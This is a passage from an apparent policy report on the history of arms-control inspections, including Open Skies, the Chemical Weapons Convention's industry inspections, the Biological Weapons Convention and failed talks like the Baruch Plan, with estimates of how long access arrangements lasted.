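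Russia limited the length of Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and kept flights away from part of its border with Georgia. The United States cited these restrictions when it left the treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty continues among the remaining members, most of which are allies.

### How deep the access went, and how long it lasted

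All five of these treaties gave rivals access to military facilities, though Open Skies did so only from the air. None of the other seven cases, all civilian arrangements (the five voluntary offers, India's plan and the Trilateral Initiative), did so in any lasting way. The United States came closest when it opened surplus material inside the US weapons complex to the IAEA.

| Treaty | Access between Washington and Moscow | Years | Why access ended |
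|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2001 | 13 | The inspection period ran out |
| START I | 1995–2009 | 15 | The treaty expired |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 9 | Pandemic, then Russian refusal |
| CFE | 1992–2007 | 15 | Russia suspended participation |
| Open Skies | 2002–2020 | 18 | The United States withdrew |

The average is 14 years. Two of the five arrangements ran for as long as the parties had agreed, and three ended early. Over a combined 70 years of access, that gives:

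3 ÷ 70 ≈ 4% per year

At that rate, a new arrangement of this kind would have about a one-in-three chance of ending early within its first decade. With only three early endings, the real risk could easily be half or twice that. The risk also probably isn't constant, since two of the three came in 2020, when relations between Washington and Moscow were already bad.

The gap between these numbers and the 1.4% limit for voluntary offers seems more likely to come from the burden on the host than from international inspectors making access last longer. A government under a voluntary offer gives up almost nothing and can keep the agreement through any crisis. Foreign officers on a missile base are a real burden, and a government in a bitter dispute has something to gain by stopping their visits.

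The military treaties nevertheless show that states can accept inspections even when they have security secrets to protect. Both sides expected large benefits, chiefly fewer surprises and a smaller arsenal on the other side, and each made concessions roughly equal to those it received. Britain and France also opened their forces under the CFE and Open Skies treaties.

### What China has accepted

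China has accepted the first kind of inspection on a small scale. Under its voluntary offer, the IAEA safeguarded a power reactor and an enrichment plant in 2024. In 2021 the agency also safeguarded a research reactor there, according to Hiroshima for Peace. China was the first of the five powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, but the protocol required little of China because it did not include complementary access.

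China has become less open about its civilian plutonium. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed to publish their stocks every year. These reports are only level 1, because nobody inspects them. China stopped publishing in 2016, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) covers the latest round, and China was missing again. The United States also skipped a year but then resumed.

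China has never let American officials inspect its forces under an arms control treaty. It was not a party to any of the five treaties above, and it says it will not join nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. China has around 600 warheads, while those two countries each have several thousand. A country with a smaller force has more to fear from inspections, because its missiles are safer if an enemy is unsure how many it has and where they are. This concern could weaken as China's arsenal grows.

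China has made one lesser-known exception to its refusal of military inspections. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limits troops and weapons within 100 km of their shared borders and lets each side inspect the other's units there. This was a serious concession to a former enemy, since China and the Soviet Union had fought along that border in 1969. But the agreement covers only conventional forces in the border area, not nuclear weapons, and China signed it when relations with Moscow were already good.

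Relations with Washington have produced nothing similar. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

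## How did chemical weapons inspections come to cover private industry?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States, Russia and China opened privately owned factories to international inspectors on the same terms as every other member. Governments took about two decades to agree on the treaty, but it required inspections of industry from the beginning, without a voluntary stage for companies first.

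### How Moscow and Washington changed places

Governments had discussed a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961. *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, traces several of the convention's main ideas to a working group that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s. These included controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons and a mix of routine and challenge inspections. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) dates the two countries' formal talks to 1976–1980. The talks ended without a treaty, and a major reason was that Moscow tended to regard foreign inspectors as spies.

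The Soviet position began to shift in 1982, when Moscow accepted the idea of some on-site checks on the destruction of stocks. In February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could stay at destruction plants while they operated. That April, Vice President George Bush took an American draft treaty to Geneva. Meselson explains in *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention* that the easier part of the draft had states declare their weapons and factories and let inspectors check the declarations.

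Hidden weapons were harder to deal with, so the United States proposed inspections for them at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless* that this shocked other governments. The two superpowers had not yet carried out even a routine inspection of each other.

The Soviet Union objected that the strongest inspections in the American draft applied to facilities that governments owned or controlled, which included all of Soviet industry but little of American industry. The United States amended its draft in 1986 to cover private plants too, and in August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

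The United States then reconsidered "anytime, anywhere" inspections, much as it had for intermediate-range missiles, because inspectors looking for nerve gas might ask to enter a nuclear weapons laboratory or a factory making secret aircraft. In July 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology of the talks, it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a new draft on challenge inspections. This draft gave the host country more ways to limit access. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation brief against the treaty, calls the retreat a unilateral concession but credits it with speeding up the negotiations.

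Governments still disagreed widely in 1992 about how much notice and access to require for inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by the chairman of the talks, records that some would give a host country only a few hours to prepare, while others wanted 144 hours and one proposal allowed six months. Some wanted inspectors to have almost unrestricted access, while others would have let the host, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site.

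The chairman's compromise had four main parts:

- The state requesting an inspection can keep the location secret until 12 hours before the team lands.
- The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote of all its members.
- The host normally has up to 48 hours to prepare, or up to 120 if it needs to protect unrelated secrets.
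- Inspectors must get some access to the site, though the host can restrict what they see.

The 12 hours' notice therefore applies to the team's arrival in the country. Inspectors might not enter the site itself for five days.

### Rehearsals, and why companies agreed

While diplomats negotiated, governments tried out inspections at home. Lewis (1989, *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*) reported that the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had held mock inspections of chemical plants. These trials tested whether inspectors could tell what a plant was making, and helped private companies get used to the idea of being inspected. Canada and the Netherlands later reported to the Conference on Disarmament on a joint trial of a challenge inspection, and Spain reported on a trial of its own.

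Running a trial inspection did not commit a government to joining the treaty. Egypt also sent the Conference a report on a trial, but it never joined. Other governments that ran trials did join, but so did nearly every country that ran none. The trials are therefore weak evidence that practice makes a government more willing to sign. They probably did more to make the rules workable.

Industry associations helped write those rules. According to Smithson, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, supported ratification throughout and called the burden of reports and inspections "reasonable and acceptable". Iraq had made poison gas with chemicals and equipment from Western firms, and no manufacturer wanted to be publicly linked to another such program. If inspections were coming anyway, the companies preferred to help design them rather than leave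 the work to diplomats alone.

Companies also stood to lose money if their country stayed outside the treaty, which restricts members' trade in some chemicals with non-members. The American association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk if the United States did not join. The rules would also apply to competitors abroad, which addressed the complaint West German and Japanese companies had made about nuclear safeguards.

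### Three schedules and a wider class of plants

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and a few other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection against chemical weapons. Inspectors check compliance with this cap, but few companies need amounts close to it.

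Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses. Below these schedules, the treaty also covers a much larger class of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because some of them, such as pesticide plants, have equipment that could make weapons.

| Class | Example | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above | Notice | Maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
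| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

(The Schedule 2 thresholds are for most chemicals on that list. A few especially toxic ones have much lower limits.)

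Negotiators disagreed most about the wider class of plants. Some governments wanted to inspect a few plants thoroughly, some wanted to inspect many lightly, and some wanted no inspections beyond Schedule 3. The chairman decided that nobody could settle this in theory. His draft required members to declare these plants from the start but delayed inspections until the treaty's fourth year. Inspections would then begin unless members decided otherwise in the third year.

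Two arrangements protect companies. The first is a facility agreement, which the government and the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, usually conclude for Schedule 2 sites. It sets out in advance where inspectors go and what they may examine. The second is managed access, which lets the host hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit inspectors to a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random, or admit one inspector instead of the whole team. They can also limit a chemical test to whether a listed substance is present, so that it doesn't reveal a product's recipe. A host that uses these methods in a challenge inspection must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

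### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a private British company makes 500 tonnes a year of malathion, an insecticide that contains phosphorus and sulphur. It isn't on any schedule, so the plant falls into the wider class. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The company's output is over 30 tonnes, so British law requires it to declare the site. It reports its location, its main activities and the range its output falls in, but not its production method.
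2. A government office checks the report and sends it to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year.
3. Output is also over 200 tonnes, so the OPCW can inspect. It chooses sites partly at random.
4. If it picks this one, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice. British officials accompany the inspectors. (The guide for escorts from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the job of protecting the plant's confidential information as well as clearing up inspectors' doubts.)
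5. The company briefs the team and shows it around. The inspectors compare equipment and records with the declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples.
6. The team reviews its preliminary findings with the officials within 24 hours of finishing. It writes a factual report within ten days, the government can comment, and the final version goes to the head of the OPCW within 30 days of the inspection. It stays confidential.

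The company's duty to let inspectors in comes from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, not from any agreement with the OPCW, so the treaty applies to private plants only where a country has passed such a law. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of its 193 members (68%) had all the basic legislation, 36 had some of it, and 26 had none or hadn't reported any. Most of those 26 probably have little chemical industry, but a company there might have no legal duty to cooperate.

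### About one plant in twenty each year

The British company might wait a long time for its inspection. The figures below come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) and cover the ten years from 2016 to 2025:

| Class | Yearly declarations, added up | Inspections | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 105 | 11 | 10% |
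| Schedule 3 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| Other organic chemicals | 773 | 40 | 5% |
| Total | 914 | 51 | 6% |

The true shares are slightly uncertain because the department counts organisations, some of which may have several sites or be too small to inspect. The period also includes the pandemic. At 5% a year, the chance that a given plant gets at least one visit in ten years is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The treaty itself keeps the number low. For Schedule 3 and the wider class together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. Britain had 70 such declarants in 2024:

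3 + (0.05 × 70) = 6.5

The OPCW carried out six inspections there in those classes that year, nearly all it was allowed. A country with 340 sites reaches the limit of 20 inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites can have no more than 2% of them inspected, so the largest chemical industries have the smallest share of their sites inspected. China marked its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That is about 18 a year since the treaty took effect.

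The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year worldwide before the pandemic. Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) put the total at 3,000 inspections by August 2015, with inspectable plants in over 80 countries. The yearly target fell to 200 by 2024. According to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the target was due to be 210 in 2026 and return to 241 in 2027. India had objected to the 2026 figure. At 241 a year, inspections would reach about 5% of the world's roughly 5,000 inspectable sites, close to the British rate.

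This inspection regime is a weak form of level 3 on the 0-to-4 scale. It may discourage a large company from making weapons at a declared plant, since discovery would ruin the company. Like other routine inspections, it offers little protection against secret plants.

### Seven years to the first American plant

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993, but the Senate approved it only in April 1997, days before it took effect. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* had stated that member states must require their commercial chemical industries to file declarations and admit inspectors. Congress still took until October 1998 to pass the law that made this possible, and agencies then argued for months over who would carry it out.

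By mid-June 1999 inspectors had visited 120 commercial plants in other countries and none in the United States, which had the largest chemical industry at the time. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until Washington declared its plants. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000, more than seven years after the treaty was signed and three years after it took effect. They had visited Schedule 2 plants in Britain in 1998.

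The American law also contained three exemptions:

- The president may refuse a challenge inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right.
- Inspectors may not take samples out of the country for analysis, even though foreign laboratories offer the most convincing independent test.
- A plant handling a mixture with a Schedule 3 chemical has to declare it only if the chemical makes up at least 80%. Government and industry representatives had informally agreed with other countries on 30%.

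Smithson argues that the companies did not ask for these exemptions. If she is right, the resistance came mainly from politicians worried about sovereignty and military secrets. On paper, the first exemption lowers the United States from level 4 to level 3, at least when a president wants to keep inspectors out, but nobody has tested it.

Two other governments told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the American ban on exporting samples. Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments for limiting the tagging and sampling of their weapons, and India objected to weighing equipment. In one early inspection, American escorts would not lend the team a plug adapter or let it buy one, because an adapter was not approved equipment. Smithson wrote this only two years after the treaty took effect, and she notes that cooperation was already improving.

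### The inspection that nobody has requested

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The treaty has been in force for more than 29 years, so by the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, the chance of a request in a given year is probably below about 10%. The OPCW still trains for these inspections, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

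A lack of suspicion can't explain this. Britain blamed Russia after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018. It asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical was used but did not request an inspection in Russia.

Requesting an inspection carries several risks for a government. It has to accuse another state openly and may have to reveal what its spies know. The accused state can respond with a request of its own. The biggest risk is that the inspectors may find nothing. With up to five days to prepare, a guilty state could move the evidence and then benefit from a clean report. The treaty encourages governments to ask questions privately first.

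Another explanation, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. The patron probably matters because it can retaliate. It can't count on blocking a request, which takes three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes. For AI, the team proposes that unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

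The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as some defenders of the treaty say. But a lack of requests does little to confirm this, because states might also make none if they had concluded that nobody would ever use the power.

### Syria without a challenge inspection

Syria would have been the obvious place for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, under a deal between the United States and Russia that averted American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and material for making them, and inspectors verified their destruction. But reports of chemical attacks continued, and the OPCW came to believe that Syria had not declared everything.

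Members relied on bodies with narrower tasks instead of requesting a challenge inspection. A Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration for more than 11 years. A Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, established whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint body with the United Nations named culprits from 2016 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian and Syrian objections, to let the organisation name culprits itself, and it created the Investigation and Identification Team.

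Syria did not cooperate with that team, so the investigators worked from outside the country. They interviewed witnesses, studied images and compared chemical traces from attack sites with samples from Syria's declared stock. By January 2026 the team had issued four reports blaming Syrian government forces and one blaming Islamic State. Investigators can thus identify a violator without its consent, at least after an attack has left victims and residue, but finding an unused stockpile is much harder.

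Access improved after President Assad fell in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in and accepted the Investigation and Identification Team's mandate. From March 2025 to early 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 places, took 19 samples and collected over 6,000 documents. OPCW (2026) puts the number of suspected locations at over 100, so the inspectors had seen perhaps a fifth of them. Syria says it has neither the money nor the expertise to finish the job alone.

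Even when the host cooperated, evidence could disappear before inspectors arrived. In January 2026 a team went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The work was still continuing in October 2026, when the OPCW issued its 157th progress report on Syria, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

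### Did the regime begin as voluntary?

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) were voluntary only in that states could choose whether to join. Companies in member states had to accept them and had not previously admitted OPCW inspectors voluntarily. The trial inspections came closest, but governments ran those to test a treaty they were already negotiating. A count of voluntary arrangements that later became binding should therefore exclude the CWC.

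Inspections came closest to expanding gradually in the wider class of plants, where they were delayed. Britain had no inspection in that class until 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, but by 2025 it had received 93, more than in Schedules 2 and 3 combined. However, members had agreed to this step in advance, and stopping it would have taken a new decision. Carrying out a step already agreed is easier than persuading governments to accept an extension they never signed up to.

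As evidence about acceptance, the case is strong. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. Many members have no plants to inspect, so a stricter calculation uses the 80 or so countries that do and adds the three holdouts with a substantial chemical industry:

80 ÷ (80 + 3) ≈ 96%

Unlike the comparable figure for nuclear safeguards, this figure includes all five permanent members of the Security Council at level 3, with inspections covering their private industry. No state has withdrawn from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

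Acceptance required unusually little sacrifice, however. American law already required the Army to destroy its chemical weapons whether or not the United States joined, and its commanders did not think they needed poison gas to deter a chemical attack. Companies gave up some privacy but could keep making and selling nearly all their products.

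## Where did states refuse inspections?

In at least six major negotiations since 1945, governments discussed inspections and then signed a treaty without them, or signed nothing. Until the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union refused most often. Later, the United States turned down inspections of rocket launches and biological facilities, and Pakistan blocked talks on nuclear bomb material.

### The Baruch Plan

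In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. American advisers had concluded a few months earlier that inspectors could not prevent cheating if national governments ran the plants. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

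Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and said the authority would interfere in its economy. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

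In 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspections of declared plants, and the Western majority rejected them as too weak. Two decades later, the United States accepted much the same kind of inspection for other countries under the NPT. The Soviet Union, for its part, refused Baruch's plan, which would have stopped its work on a bomb while only the Americans knew how to build one. The two sides signed no agreement, and the Soviet Union, which had kept working throughout, tested its first bomb in August 1949.

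### Three inspections a year or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in October 1958 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, as Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The two sides gradually moved closer on the number:

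| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

(The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in late 1961 and renewed it about a year later.)

The Soviet Union said it was worried about espionage. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, Soviet negotiators accepted that seismic data might need checking but wanted inspections to be voluntary. Voluntary inspections would have been level 2 on the 0-to-4 scale.

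A simple calculation shows what the last four inspections were worth. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. The chance of visiting the right place would be:

3 ÷ 50 = 6%, or 7 ÷ 50 = 14%

If five of the 50 were secret tests, inspectors choosing at random would have about a 28% chance of visiting at least one with three inspections, and 55% with seven. Real inspectors would choose better than that, though they might also visit the right place and find no proof.

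People could disagree about whether a 28% risk of exposure was enough to deter a government. Daley argues that neither side's number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. American opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents assumed the conditions that made it easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so he had to consider how much certainty the doubters required.

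In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind they had thought required inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force.

### The missile freeze

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. It also had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have made the American lead permanent.

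American officials had doubts of their own, which Coe and Vaynman document from government papers. Inspectors checking the part of a missile that re-enters the atmosphere might learn how its warhead worked, or how it was designed to get past defences. Officials decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American missile plants, but that they could not verify a freeze without inspecting Soviet ones. At one stage Moscow itself proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them, so its objection was not to inspections as such. (It had also accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they did not threaten its military secrets.)

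Nobody signed a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos and submarines. Satellites could not reliably count the missiles themselves, so the two governments limited launchers instead.

Coe and Vaynman add that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Counting every such proposal as American acceptance and Soviet refusal would therefore overstate how willing the United States was to be inspected.

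### Weapons against satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The Soviet Union had tested a spacecraft that approached its target in orbit and exploded. American officials wanted such weapons dismantled but doubted they could confirm that none remained. Soviet officials wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which could also approach satellites. The talks lapsed in 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any prospect of resuming them soon.

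In the 1980s the Soviet Union pressed for a ban on weapons in space. President Reagan told Congress in 1984 that he had found no further agreement on such weapons that would serve American interests, citing the difficulty of verification as a major reason. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate to examine payloads at launch sites before they went into space. The United States did not take up the proposal, and the two sides signed no agreement.

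Washington's doubts had some basis, since checking payloads would not reveal a missile or laser that attacked satellites from the ground. But the United States was developing an anti-satellite missile, which destroyed a satellite in a 1985 test, and it wanted to keep the option of missile defences in space. Inspectors at its launch sites would also have seen its spy satellites. A government that wants a weapon has a motive to say that nobody could verify a ban on it, so the stated reason deserves less weight here than in the test ban talks.

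### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In the late 1960s, Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, partly because governments might agree to such a ban without first settling the argument over inspections. Its draft would still have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints. The Soviet Union rejected this, and under the final 1972 text, complaints go to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

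The United States went along with the weaker text. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and his advisers thought germ weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. If an enemy would gain little by cheating, they could accept a ban they had no way to check.

The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to investigate. In 2022 Russia became the first member to take a complaint to the Security Council under the convention, accusing the United States of biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

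Since the 1980s the main substitute for inspection has been self-reporting. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports, which now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, among other things. CBW Events (2025), which follows the convention's meetings, counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The convention had 187 members at the end of 2024:

113 ÷ 187 ≈ 60%

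Nearly four decades after members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began exchanging information, two in five still did not report. Participation was nevertheless at a record high at the time, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is the convention's entire secretariat, and members agreed in 2022 to increase its staff from three people to four.

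The reports also have limited value as evidence. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. The Soviet Union filed reports while its weapons programme was running.

A state's willingness to report is also a poor guide to whether it will admit inspectors. Algeria, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia all report regularly under the biological convention (level 1), yet none of them had the IAEA's Additional Protocol for nuclear technology (level 4) in force in June 2025.

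### Trial inspections and the draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but some combinations could be useful.

Several governments meanwhile ran trial inspections. Britain held them at home, and Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint one at a vaccine plant. The results were fairly encouraging, because inspectors learned much from interviewing staff and comparing equipment with records, and companies could protect most of their secrets by controlling access. But the hosts were cooperative and had no violations to hide.

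Visits between rivals went worse. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to open biological sites to each other, and Russian officials toured plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer in 1994. The arrangement broke down over access to Russia's military laboratories. The United States also passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite.

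Formal negotiations on a protocol to the convention began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages with these main provisions:

- Members would declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain other sites.
- A new international body would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, with the host controlling access.
- Members could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

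The random visits would have been a weak form of level 3, and the investigations a restricted level 4.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text would not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence and company secrets at risk. Both objections were reasonable, since a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a small sample of germs can grow into a large stock. But fixing one would have made the other worse, because the access inspectors need to catch cheaters also exposes secrets.

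The concern about biodefence was at least partly real. That September, the press reported that American agencies had built a small production plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The US government considered this work defensive but would have found it awkward to explain to an inspector.

The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American rejection was enough to stop them. CBW Events reports that a number of delegates wanted to continue. Other members might have blocked the final text even if the United States had not, because some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological technology and Western exporters resisted.

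### Drug companies and chemical companies

American chemical manufacturers had supported inspections of their own plants. The American drug industry's association supported a ban on biological weapons but opposed routine and random visits. It would accept an investigation only where there was evidence of a violation. European biotechnology companies took a similar position.

The difference came partly from the secrets at stake. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which a thief could regrow from a few stolen cells. A chemical recipe is easier to protect during a visit. Drug companies also worried that a visit would make the public suspicious of them. Chemical companies were already embarrassed by sales to Iraq and could use inspections to clear their name.

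Unlike the chemical treaty, the draft biological protocol also did not threaten the exports of countries that stayed out, so a drug company would bear the cost of inspections and gain little commercially.

Wasil and colleagues attribute an American refusal of biological verification to concern about proprietary information. Daley lists commercial confidentiality as one of several disputes, alongside biodefence and export controls. Daley's account fits better, because European companies objected too and their governments still supported the draft. The United States had a large biodefence programme to protect and an administration sceptical of new arms control treaties.

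### Verification returns to the agenda

Members next agreed to discuss verification formally in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By mid-August 2026 it had met for 52 working days. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports a clear consensus that the convention's 2027 review conference should create another working group, on compliance and verification.

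Delegates disagreed in February 2026 even about that group's agenda. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted it to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Delegates also argued over whether to mention "legally-binding" measures, and the United States questioned the phrase again in August. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the two delegations that had recently objected to the draft as a whole were Iran and Russia.

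By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close the group is to success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole document, and the remaining paragraphs include some of the most disputed. The group scheduled its final session for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without a deal.

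At their annual meeting in December 2025, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They therefore discussed nothing of substance. CBW Events notes that about a dozen delegations spoke on the dispute and none explicitly supported Russia's position, but they could not overrule Russia because decisions required consensus.

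### The treaty on bomb material

The need for consensus has also held up a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. President Eisenhower proposed a halt with inspections in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union rejected it in 1957. President Clinton revived the idea in 1993, and the UN General Assembly called, without a vote, for a treaty with effective international verification. The 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated for a few weeks in 1998 and then stalled.

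The United States began opposing inspections in 2004. It argued that inspectors would need so much access to detect cheating that they could endanger national security, and that they might still fail to detect it. In 2006 it proposed a treaty without international inspections. President Obama reversed that policy in 2009, and the conference agreed to begin work.

Pakistan then blocked the talks. It said a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent advantage because India already had more material. Pakistan wanted a treaty to cover existing stocks as well. It objected mainly to the limit rather than to the inspectors, so better verification would not have resolved the objection. The conference has not produced a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each announced that they stopped making such material for weapons, but no treaty entitles inspectors to check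 those claims.

### How long refusals lasted, and why

Refusals did not always last. Three of these six subjects later got a treaty with inspections, at least in part. The NPT of 1968 covered peaceful nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, START I covered long-range missiles in 1991, and the 1996 treaty covered underground tests. Measured from the Baruch Plan, the freeze proposal and the start of the test ban talks, the average delay before signature was:

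(22 + 27 + 38) ÷ 3 = 29 years

None of the six produced an agreement with inspections within ten years. Earlier sections covered two more cases. The chemical weapons treaty was signed 17 years after formal US-Soviet talks began, and the intermediate-range missile treaty about six years after the first American proposal. Counting both, one case in eight (13%) went from a first serious proposal or the opening of talks to a signed agreement with inspections within a decade. Eight prominent cases cannot give a precise rate, but the estimated chance of such an agreement in the next ten years should be well below the chance in the next fifty.

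The table separates the reasons governments gave from those that seem likely from other evidence. Most of the six refusals had several reasons. Fear of espionage probably played some part in all six, and in five, governments said the proposed checks would not work.

| Negotiation | Main refuser | Espionage | Checks would not work | Expected advantage | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
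| Baruch Plan, 1946–48 | Soviet Union | Likely | Stated by the West about the Soviet counter-offer | Likely | – |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Soviet Union | Stated | Stated by American critics | – | Likely, in the US Senate |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Both | Likely | – | Likely | – |
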